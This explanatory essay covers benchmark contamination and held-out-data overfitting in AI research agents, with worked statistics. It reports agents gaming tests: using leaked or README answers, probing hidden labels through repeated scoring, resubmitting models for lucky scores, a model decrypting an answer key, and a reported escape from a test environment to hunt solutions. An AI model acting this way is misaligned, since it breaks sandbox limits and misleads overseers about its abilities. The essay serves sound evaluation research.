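A model with web access during a test can look up the answers even if it hasn't memorised them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, each agent retrieved a page whose address matched a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. In some logs, the agent wrote that it had found the official answer and used it in place of its own.

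The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. The questions might just have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which most likely means percentage points, since the chart behind that number plots differences in accuracy. With about 85 such questions per agent, a 15-point drop means about 13 fewer correct answers, which lowers the score on the whole exam by half a point.

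The effect varied between benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the agents found copies of only about 1% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they found copies of 2% to 4% of the questions but did no better on those than on the rest. The agents could answer most GPQA questions without searching, so they had less to gain from finding a copy.

Han and colleagues checked only web addresses on one site. This misses copies elsewhere, and a matching address does not prove that the page contained the answer. When they limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. The drop could mean that newer pages on other sites contain leaked answers, but the date limit may also have removed legitimate evidence.

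Blocking leaked pages can lower scores by more than the leak had raised them. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from a searchable collection and let agents search the rest. The agents averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. The irrelevant documents apparently led them away from answers they already knew. A block that removes useful pages along with the leaked ones could lower scores in the same way.

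In June 2026, a second study looked at what the retrieved pages contained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available search agent, on 6,803 medical and scientific questions from six benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds of leak:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts test questions.
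- Question-context leakage: a retrieved page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a retrieved page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They found the first kind by matching addresses against a list of patterns, and the second by measuring the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question. A language model read the page to find explicit answers. In a check against human labels on one benchmark, the model found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

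The table shows how often the agent retrieved an explicit answer, and how often its current answer was right just before and after the retrieval.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
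| HLE-149 (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

These jumps overstate the benefit, because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer. On MedQA it scored 89% with no web access, so it would eventually have got many of these questions right anyway. The other two kinds of leak had no consistent benefit. For example, on questions where the only leak was a suspicious address among the results, the agent scored higher than on clean questions in some benchmarks and lower in others.

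Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. The figure matches the results for HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions without any suspicious address. This gap is weak evidence of inflation because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, those answers raised its overall score by two percentage points.

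MedMCQA allows a better estimate. The agent got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right, and about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about two and a half points to its overall score. But widely copied exam questions could well be easier than the rest, in which case the leaks added less.

Frequent leaks do not always raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaked answers could have helped only slightly.

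### How a small leak can reverse a ranking

The formula for duplicated rows, d(r − a), also gives the overstatement here. Now d is the share of questions for which the agent obtains the answer, r is its accuracy on those questions, and a is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak.

Suppose that without leaked answers, agent A would get 1,000 of 2,500 questions right (40%) and agent B would get 1,025 (41%). Agent A finds leaked answers to 85 of the questions (3.4%). It would have got 34 of these right anyway, but now it gets 80, which raises its total to 1,046 (41.8%). Agent A therefore scores higher than agent B, although it is the weaker agent.

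The half-point effect in Han and colleagues' study would not have reversed this order, and it is smaller than the roughly one point by which chance moves a 40% score on 2,500 questions. But leaked answers almost always raise the score, so testing the agent again, or on more questions of the same kind, would not average out the error.

Pang and colleagues found larger effects when they checked five openly available search agents on BrowseComp. The share of runs in which an agent reached benchmark material ranged from 2.1% to 11.2%. The agent with the highest share, Agents-A1, scored 91.6% on the affected questions, but 46.5% after the researchers blocked the leaks. Blocking the leaks cut its overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%, in line with the formula (0.112 × 45.1 ≈ 5.1 points). Three of the other four agents lost less than a point.

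This dropped Agents-A1 below Pang and colleagues' own model, which scored 61.6%. Pang and colleagues had an interest in this result, and they report their model's score only with the leaks blocked, so the original ranking compared a score with leaks blocked to one without. Readers make the same comparison when they compare scores from different papers without checking whether each team blocked leaks.

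Stronger agents may gain less from leaked answers. Anthropic found 11 leaked solutions among Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp answers and reran those questions without the leaks. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 leaked solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could solve five of those questions without the leak. In another BrowseComp setup, Anthropic marked the leaked solutions as wrong, which avoids rerunning the questions but probably lowers the score too far.

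### Answers left in files and version history

An agent with no web access may still find a test's answer in the files it is given. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in a realistic setting. The term also covers answers found on the web.

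Software benchmarks are prone to this because many use bugs that programmers fixed long ago. A project's version history records every change to its code, so it may include the real fix. In its own tests, CAISI also found a security challenge whose solution had accidentally stayed in a configuration file. In other cases, an agent with internet access downloaded a newer version of the software and read the fix there.

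Such successes were rare in CAISI's logs. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report solution contamination in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a security benchmark, and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. Both figures are lower bounds, since the tool that searched the logs may have missed cases. They are also averages over many models. The two SWE-bench cases came from OpenAI's o3, which attempted 498 tasks, so they could have raised only that model's score, by 0.4 percentage points. The logs are from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may be better at finding such answers.

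A research task's documentation can contain the answer. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to learn to solve several differential equations from training examples. It was scored on how close its predictions came to the true solutions at held-out points. A README file describing the folder's contents gave the exact solution to one of the equations. The agent checked that this formula met the equation's boundary conditions, then submitted it without fitting a model or reading the training data. Its error was close to zero.

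The formula is correct and would hold at any new point on the same curve. But a reader would take the score as evidence that the agent's method can learn solutions from data, and the agent had no such method. Testing the agent on an equation whose formula wasn't in the README would have exposed this. Whoever prepared the task is partly to blame, since anyone starting work in an unfamiliar folder should read the README.

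### When looking something up is legitimate

Research involves looking things up, so a ban on outside information would rule out competent work along with cheating. Suppose an agent has to forecast river floods and is tested on last year's floods. Finding a published forecasting method, adapting it and fitting it to the training data is ordinary research. But if the agent finds last year's river levels on a government website and submits them as forecasts, its score is worthless as a measure of forecasting skill.

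Both pieces of information are public, and the agent can find them with the same search tool. But someone forecasting next year's floods would have the method but not that year's river levels, which nobody has measured yet. Leakage is the use of information that would be missing when the model is applied, so only the use of river levels counts as leakage.

By the same test, the agent's use of the README formula in Fei and colleagues' example is leakage, because new equations do not come with their solutions. For a second equation, the agent used a known mathematical technique to derive the solution from the equation and starting values given in the task. This is not leakage, because the technique would also work on a new equation of the same type, but the agent still failed to do the task, which was to learn from data.

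Whether finding a published answer counts as contamination sometimes depends on the claim being tested. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions taken from the abstracts of medical papers. Valyu, a search agent that draws on curated sources, found no leaked answers in 100 MedQA questions, but it can search the medical database from which PubMedQA was built. Wang and colleagues report contamination in 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions in one part of their paper and 78% in another. The agent should open the abstract if the claim is that it can find out what published studies concluded, but doing so gives away the answer if the claim is that it can work out a study's conclusion from the evidence.

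Evaluators need a rule for identifying leaks that they can apply to thousands of pages. Wang and colleagues count a page as an explicit leak only if it contains both long word-for-word passages of the question and the correct answer. They treat textbooks, clinical guidelines and similar questions about a different patient as legitimate. This rule is clear, but it would miss a page that paraphrases the question and then answers it.

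CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a restriction that was too broad. In a test where agents must exploit a known software flaw, the old instructions barred them from looking up any further details of the flaw, even though human security researchers would normally read the program's source code. The new instructions allow agents to read the source code but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks.

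A published method can contain information about the test set. If its inventors chose its settings by trying many on a public test set, an agent that copies those settings gets an advantage on that test set without seeing any answers.

### What the countermeasures miss

Blocking known sources is the simplest defence against leaks through search. Pang and colleagues' filter blocks websites that host benchmarks and any query or address containing a benchmark's name, but it cannot block copies that nobody has listed. Wang and colleagues had to look for medical questions on flashcard sites, exam-preparation sites and social media as well as on Hugging Face. Restricting access to the original dataset also helps little, because people with access upload copies. Some copies that Han and colleagues found lacked the canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise a benchmark and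 keep it out of their training data.

Blocking more sites makes the test less realistic, because Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub hold many of the datasets and programs that a research agent legitimately needs. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, while agents in its security tests can install software and visit a few approved sites. An offline test still needs a clean working folder, without later version history or leftover solutions.

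A capable agent can also get past technical barriers. In two BrowseComp tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Willison (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for a benchmark's solutions.

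New questions protect against both memorised and published answers, but only for a while. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are available on Hugging Face, so later models may train on them and agents may find them. Replacing the questions regularly would solve this but would make scores from different months harder to compare.

Private questions stay useful longer, but testing a commercial model on them means sending them to the company that runs it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have had to retain the questions under its own rules. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for wrong answers or unfair questions.

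Memorisation probes test for traces of a benchmark in a model. Some give the model the opening words of a test question to complete, while others measure whether it assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording. A positive result is evidence that the model saw the text, but not that this raised its score. A negative result does not rule out contamination, since the model may have seen a translation or paraphrase, and later training can hide the traces. Singh's method measures the effect on the score, but it requires control over what the model is trained on, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial model's past training.

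When answers leak during a test, evaluators can read the logs, remove the leaked source and rerun the affected questions, as Anthropic did. The new results let them estimate how much the leaks inflated the score. This works only for the leaks they find, and Anthropic's first search of its logs missed some that a later search found. Outsiders can do even less with many commercial research agents, which provide a summary and a list of links but no full record of the search.

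## Scoring many attempts on the same held-out data

A test score can be too high even if no test row or answer has leaked. When many models are scored on the same test rows, the best score partly reflects luck on those rows, as it does with validation scores. The rows can still give a fair estimate, but only for a model that was chosen without them.

### The best of 100 equal methods

Take the earlier example of 100 equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 80%, but score them on 1,000 items instead of 5,000. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

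√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

The scores form roughly a bell curve around 80%. If the methods make their errors independently, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above 80%, so the top-scoring method will score about 83.2%. Reporting that figure overstates the method's accuracy by about 3.2 points.

The table gives the average best score for other numbers of attempts, again with a true accuracy of 80%.

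| Attempts | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |
| 10,000 | 84.9% | 81.5% |

The size of the test set matters more than the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds less than two points to the overstatement, while cutting the test set from 10,000 items to 1,000 roughly triples it.

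Real methods rarely make independent errors. If two methods with 80% accuracy did, one would be right and the other wrong on 32% of the items. For two variants of the same neural network, that figure might be only 3.2%. Most of their luck is then shared, so it moves all the scores up or down together without giving any one method an advantage. With 100 methods this similar, the best would score about 81.0% on average, an overstatement of one point instead of the three expected with independent errors.

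Real methods also differ in quality. If their true accuracies are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of three points, the top-scoring method is usually good as well as lucky, and the expected overstatement falls to about 1.2 points. Luck matters most late in a search, when the agent compares models whose true differences are smaller than the noise.

### When each score shapes the next attempt

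The calculation so far assumes that somebody chose all 100 methods before scoring any of them. Adaptive reuse, where each score influences the next choice, lets an agent accumulate chance gains over many attempts.

As an extreme example, suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A program submits 100 sets of random answers and keeps the sets that score above 50%, which average about 51.3%. It then answers each question by a majority vote among those sets, which combines their small advantages. The vote will score about 57%, compared with 54% for the best single set. With 1,000 random sets, the vote will score about 71% and the best single set only 55%. The program uses only the scores, not the questions or labels, and would still score 50% on new questions.

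An agent can do a milder version of this without intending to. Averaging the predictions of the best-scoring models and keeping every code change that raised the score are both standard techniques, and they often produce real improvement. But if the agent measures the result on the same data that guided its choices, the measured gain also includes gains due to chance. Feedback doesn't always increase this inflation, though. An agent that makes 100 small edits to one model produces 100 similar models, which limits how much any of them can gain by chance.

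### How much a score can reveal

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues worked out conditions under which people can reuse data and still get valid answers. The number of attempts turns out to matter less than how much information about the held-out data can reach the final model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a simple form of the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that the process could produce satisfies

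|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2|M| / δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of held-out items, and the error on each item is between 0 and 1. The measured error is the average over the held-out items, and the true error is the average over new data of the same kind. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, often set at 0.05, and ln is the natural logarithm. M is a list of descriptions written down before anyone uses the held-out data, and |M| is its length. Each description must lead to one model without any further use of the held-out data. A description could be a short summary of a method or a record of the feedback that the agent received.

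The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the measured error of a single model fixed in advance is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With |M| possible models, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most 2|M|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

With 1,000 held-out items and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models fixed in advance, and 9.4 points for a million. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, even a huge number of attempts widens it by a limited amount, as long as none depends on earlier scores.

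If the models do depend on earlier scores, the list has to cover every model the agent might have built in response. An exact accuracy on 1,000 items can take 1,001 different values. By its 100th attempt the agent has seen 99 scores, so there are 1,001⁹⁹ possible histories, and each could have led to a different model. The bound on the error is then 59 points, which is too large to be useful. If the agent had learned only whether each model beat the best one so far, there would be at most 2⁹⁹ histories, and the bound would be 19 points. These figures are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

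Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, also explains a general limit on scoring systems. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even roughly valid answers to more than about n² questions about a held-out set of n examples when each question may depend on earlier answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gets around this limit by giving an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all the organiser of a machine-learning competition needs. A submission that beats the current best by a set margin gets a new, rounded score. Any other submission gets the old best score again. If the best score is 80% and the margin is one point, a submission that scores 80.6% gets the answer "80%", and its owner can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. This would stop the random-answer program from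 working, because on average only about five of its 100 sets would beat all the earlier ones, even with no margin.

The Ladder's protection requires more test data. The original version's error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test items, so halving the bound takes eight times as many items. Halving the error bound for a single model on an untouched test set takes only four times as many. Hardt later found a version with added randomness whose error bound shrinks as 1/n^0.4, which reduces the requirement from eight times as many items to about 5.7.

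Bertran and colleagues use a stricter Ladder that gives the agent a single bit per attempt, "improved" or "not improved". Suppose the agent may make at most 50 attempts and the run stops after seven improvements. The seventh model to improve the score depends on the held-out data only through the positions of the improvements in the sequence, which can be arranged in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 held-out items, the formula guarantees that this model's score is within 4.7 points of the truth, compared with 2.4 points for the first model. Both limits must be set before the run starts, because choosing them afterwards to get a better guarantee would invalidate it.

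### Little overfitting in ordinary practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, with much less damage than in the worst case. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored clearly lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too. If years of reuse had mainly rewarded luck, the apparent progress should have largely disappeared. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where contestants get scores on a public leaderboard but the final ranking uses separate data.

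One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, which reduces the role of luck, as in the calculation above. Another is that in tasks with many classes, learning that an answer is wrong reveals little about the right one. With 1,000 classes it rules out only one option, whereas in a yes-or-no task it gives away the answer. Schneider and colleagues still found, in a large reanalysis of automated tuning, that overfitting to validation scores was common. It was usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings did worse than the defaults.

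Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A typical winning method can be described by its architecture, optimiser, batch size and a few other familiar choices. Such a description is too short to encode the peculiarities of thousands of validation rows.

The experiment used three instances of Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, edited training code and received a validation score for each model, for up to several hundred attempts. Each time it set a new record, a second instance compressed the method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The third, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation data, so any advantage that depended on details of the validation rows should have disappeared.

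Across eight datasets covering tabular, image, text and other tasks, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 record-setting models. When the reproducer got an empty prompt, it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts conveyed the improvements. One language-modelling recipe with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the prompt lost details such as the batch size.

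In a second experiment, the explorer got only the one-bit feedback. On all eight datasets, it did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, the validation score was within 1.9 points of accuracy on a third, untouched set.

This is good evidence that ordinary agent research need not overfit badly, but the conditions were favourable. The classification tasks had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 rows. For a model with 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, the best of 100 independent attempts would gain only about 0.8 points by luck. An agent that scores its models on 200 rows runs a much larger risk, which the experiment did not test. The 5% tolerance is also generous, since at 94% accuracy it allows a difference of 4.7 points. The formal guarantee adds little here, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation rows, the bound for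 a 32-token prompt is about 20 points. The direct comparison with the untouched set is therefore more convincing than the compression result on its own.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the explorer the validation data, told it to maximise the validation score by any means, and in several tasks used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. Of the 102 record-setting models, 38 had validation results more than 10% better than their results on the untouched set. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce any of those 38, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. The explorers had often trained on validation rows, so the experiment mostly tested whether the check catches split contamination. It gives less evidence about whether the check would catch lucky gains that build up more slowly through repeated scoring.

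### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

The problem looked worse on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions that researchers use to test agents. Each agent builds many solutions, compares them using validation scores, and submits one for a final test. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents on 22 of the competitions and found what they call systematic overfitting. They calculated that choosing each agent's final solution by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

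The gap is real, but overfitting doesn't explain all of it. Choosing solutions by test score favors those that were lucky on the test set, just as the agent's choice by validation score favors those that were lucky on the validation set. Choosing by test score would therefore win more medals even if the validation scores were unbiased.

In March 2026, many of the same researchers returned to the problem in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They first let agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores, as in earlier systems. Results on the test set peaked early and then got worse while the agents kept searching. The researchers then set aside 10% of the labelled data to score candidates during the search and another 10% to choose the final solution. A separate program did all the scoring, on the same rows every time, and the agents never saw the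 labels for those rows.

With this change, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours. The measure was percentile rank, which shows where the agent would have finished among the human contestants. With self-reported scores, the agents averaged 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With hidden, fixed scoring, they averaged 71.8 and then 76.0. These averages, from the paper's main results table, imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, but the gains stated in the paper's text are 13.0 and 18.4.

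Results differed only marginally between choosing the final solution on the search data and choosing it on the second, unused set. If agents were overfitting the search data, the first method should have done clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs, rather than from memorising the data. In some runs a bug produced a perfect validation score, which no valid solution could beat for the rest of the search.

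Noise and overfitting are more closely related than this conclusion suggests, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one that is too high. The fixed rows probably helped for the same reason that similar methods inflate scores less. An easy set of rows raises every candidate's score together, whereas with separate splits one candidate can win because its rows were easy. But the new protocol changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed rows, the hidden labels or the outside scoring program.

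Choosing by test score would still have added about four percentile points, partly again through luck on the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

Careful scoring also doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. On another set of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on 11, but only six of these held up in a manual audit. For a financial question-answering task, it had downloaded the public answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score.

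### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study from Anthropic, examined agents that could request scores without limit. The agents' research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This models, on a small scale, a future in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer.

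The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, more than twice as many as two people have in a week.

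The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially made the test set a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training), kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also inferred some of the hidden labels by changing their predictions and watching how the score responded, concentrating on the examples they were least sure about.

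Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The theory suggests that reporting coarser scores would help more than reporting fewer scores, because a Ladder that changes the reported score only after a clear improvement would usually hide the effect of changing a single prediction.

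Agents also found shortcuts that did not involve repeated scoring. In a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In a coding task, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted these shortcuts, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

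The chat score of 0.97 is therefore hard to take at face value, though luck alone is unlikely to explain it. If the teacher and the ceiling were 20 points apart, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.97 would require a gain of about 15 points in accuracy, far more than a lucky seed usually adds.

Results on other data are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score is half the chat result but twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but on coding the student performed worse than its teacher. At least one of the agents' methods was therefore a real advance, although its chat score overstated how well it would work on code.

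The team also tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training system, using Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was a different one, with a chat PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work in production. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

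### The August 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a stricter design. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and typically tried 150 to 220 methods.

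The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and never saw the test questions. Each model was tested on three to five benchmarks. Its score was the geometric mean of its improvements, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark, so it was hard to win through luck or a trick on just one. A second program checked the code for forbidden data before training. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden from the agents.

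Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmarks that guided the search. More importantly, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. For further tests, the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. They point out that this turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set for that choice, so they used a separate test in which another model holds conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The chosen methods also beat the untrained model in almost all of these tests.

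The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, whose ideas scored lower. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. This bias could be substantial, as the benchmarks had only around 200 test examples on average. If 150 independent methods all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score about 7.5 points too high by luck on a single benchmark of that size, though less on a combination of several.

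Some agents noticed that resubmitting a model could raise its score by chance. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

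Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when only one benchmark guides the search. They targeted prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmark that guided the search. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

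Such a large difference probably arose because the method learned something specific to that benchmark, such as the way it words the hidden instructions, rather than because of lucky test rows. If so, the method would also score well on more questions from the same benchmark, and the result would be overstated only if somebody claimed that the method protects against prompt injection in general. The Ladder and the description-length bound do not prevent this kind of overstatement, because they compare a score with performance on new data from the same source.

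A final check tested whether a higher place on the leaderboard meant better behaviour in the test conversations, which a judge scored from 1 to 10 (lower is safer). For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-leaderboard method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The mid-leaderboard methods therefore already provided most of the benefit. The differences above that point may be largely luck, or the benefits may really level off. Four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to tell which.

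## Choosing what to report after seeing the results

An agent that runs twenty sound experiments and writes up only the four with the best results can mislead readers even if every number in the paper is accurate. The Ladder and similar methods don't prevent this post-hoc selection, because they only limit how far an agent can inflate a score by reusing one test set.

Suppose an agent compares a new method with an old one on 20 datasets, and the two are equally good on all of them. Chance moves the measured difference on each dataset up or down by about one percentage point. If the agent reports only the four datasets that most favour the new method, that method will seem better by about 1.3 points on average. Rerunning the code on those four datasets will give the same figures, so it won't reveal the selection.

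Fresh data from those four datasets would expose the error, because the advantage would disappear. But if the new method really were better on those four and worse on the other sixteen, the gain would appear in every replication on those four, and a paper claiming that the method is better in general would still be wrong.

Circular validation, a check that would pass whether or not the claim is true, can also mislead even when every reported number is correct. If a check passes 90% of the time for true claims and 10% of the time for false ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine. A check that always passes leaves the odds unchanged, so passing it is not evidence for the claim.

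In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 ways to inflate a result. Many are forms of post-hoc selection, such as choosing easier benchmarks, cutting a benchmark into subsets until the method wins, and training with many random seeds and keeping the best. They think some of these, such as choosing easier benchmarks, could plausibly be accidental. The list shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

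### Swapping the test scores

Luo and colleagues tested whether test scores influence which experiments Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 choose to build on. A language model makes that choice in both systems, and they call it the reward function. The influence of test scores is hard to tell from an ordinary run, because a good model tends to do well on the training, validation and test sets.

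For each system, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects on the symbol task, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then copied each group and inverted only the test scores, so that the best candidate had the lowest score and the worst had the highest. The reward function chose from each group ten times, making 200 choices per system with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones.

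| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were inverted, both systems chose the top candidate much less often. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time, which it had never done with the original scores. If the reward functions had ignored test scores, inverting the scores would have made no difference beyond chance. But test scores were not the only influence. A function that used only test scores would have picked the worst candidate about 80% of the time, and Agent Laboratory did so only 10% of the time.

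Test rows are as informative about a model's quality as validation rows, so someone who just wants the best model has reason to look at both when choosing it. But the system should not then report the same test score as its estimate of performance on new data. The inverted candidates should also have looked suspicious, since a model that does worst in training and validation but best on the test probably has a bug.

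The experiment does not measure how much this inflates the reported scores. In an ordinary run, validation and test scores mostly agree, so seeing the test scores usually changes the choice only between close candidates. If five models had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, picking the one with the highest test score would inflate the reported accuracy by about half a point with 10,000 test rows, or 3.3 points with 200. The reward function is used for many such choices over a project, which could inflate the scores further.

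The result also provides little evidence about intent, because both systems' developers gave the reward function access to the test results it used. Luo and colleagues tested what the function picks and did not examine the finished papers, although later work builds on the picked experiment.

### Easy datasets and arbitrary metrics

In the benchmark test, the systems had to choose four of the 20 versions of the symbol task. Luo and colleagues sorted the versions into five difficulty tiers, which they hid from the systems. In half of the trials, they showed the systems the best previous score on each version, which was higher for easier versions.

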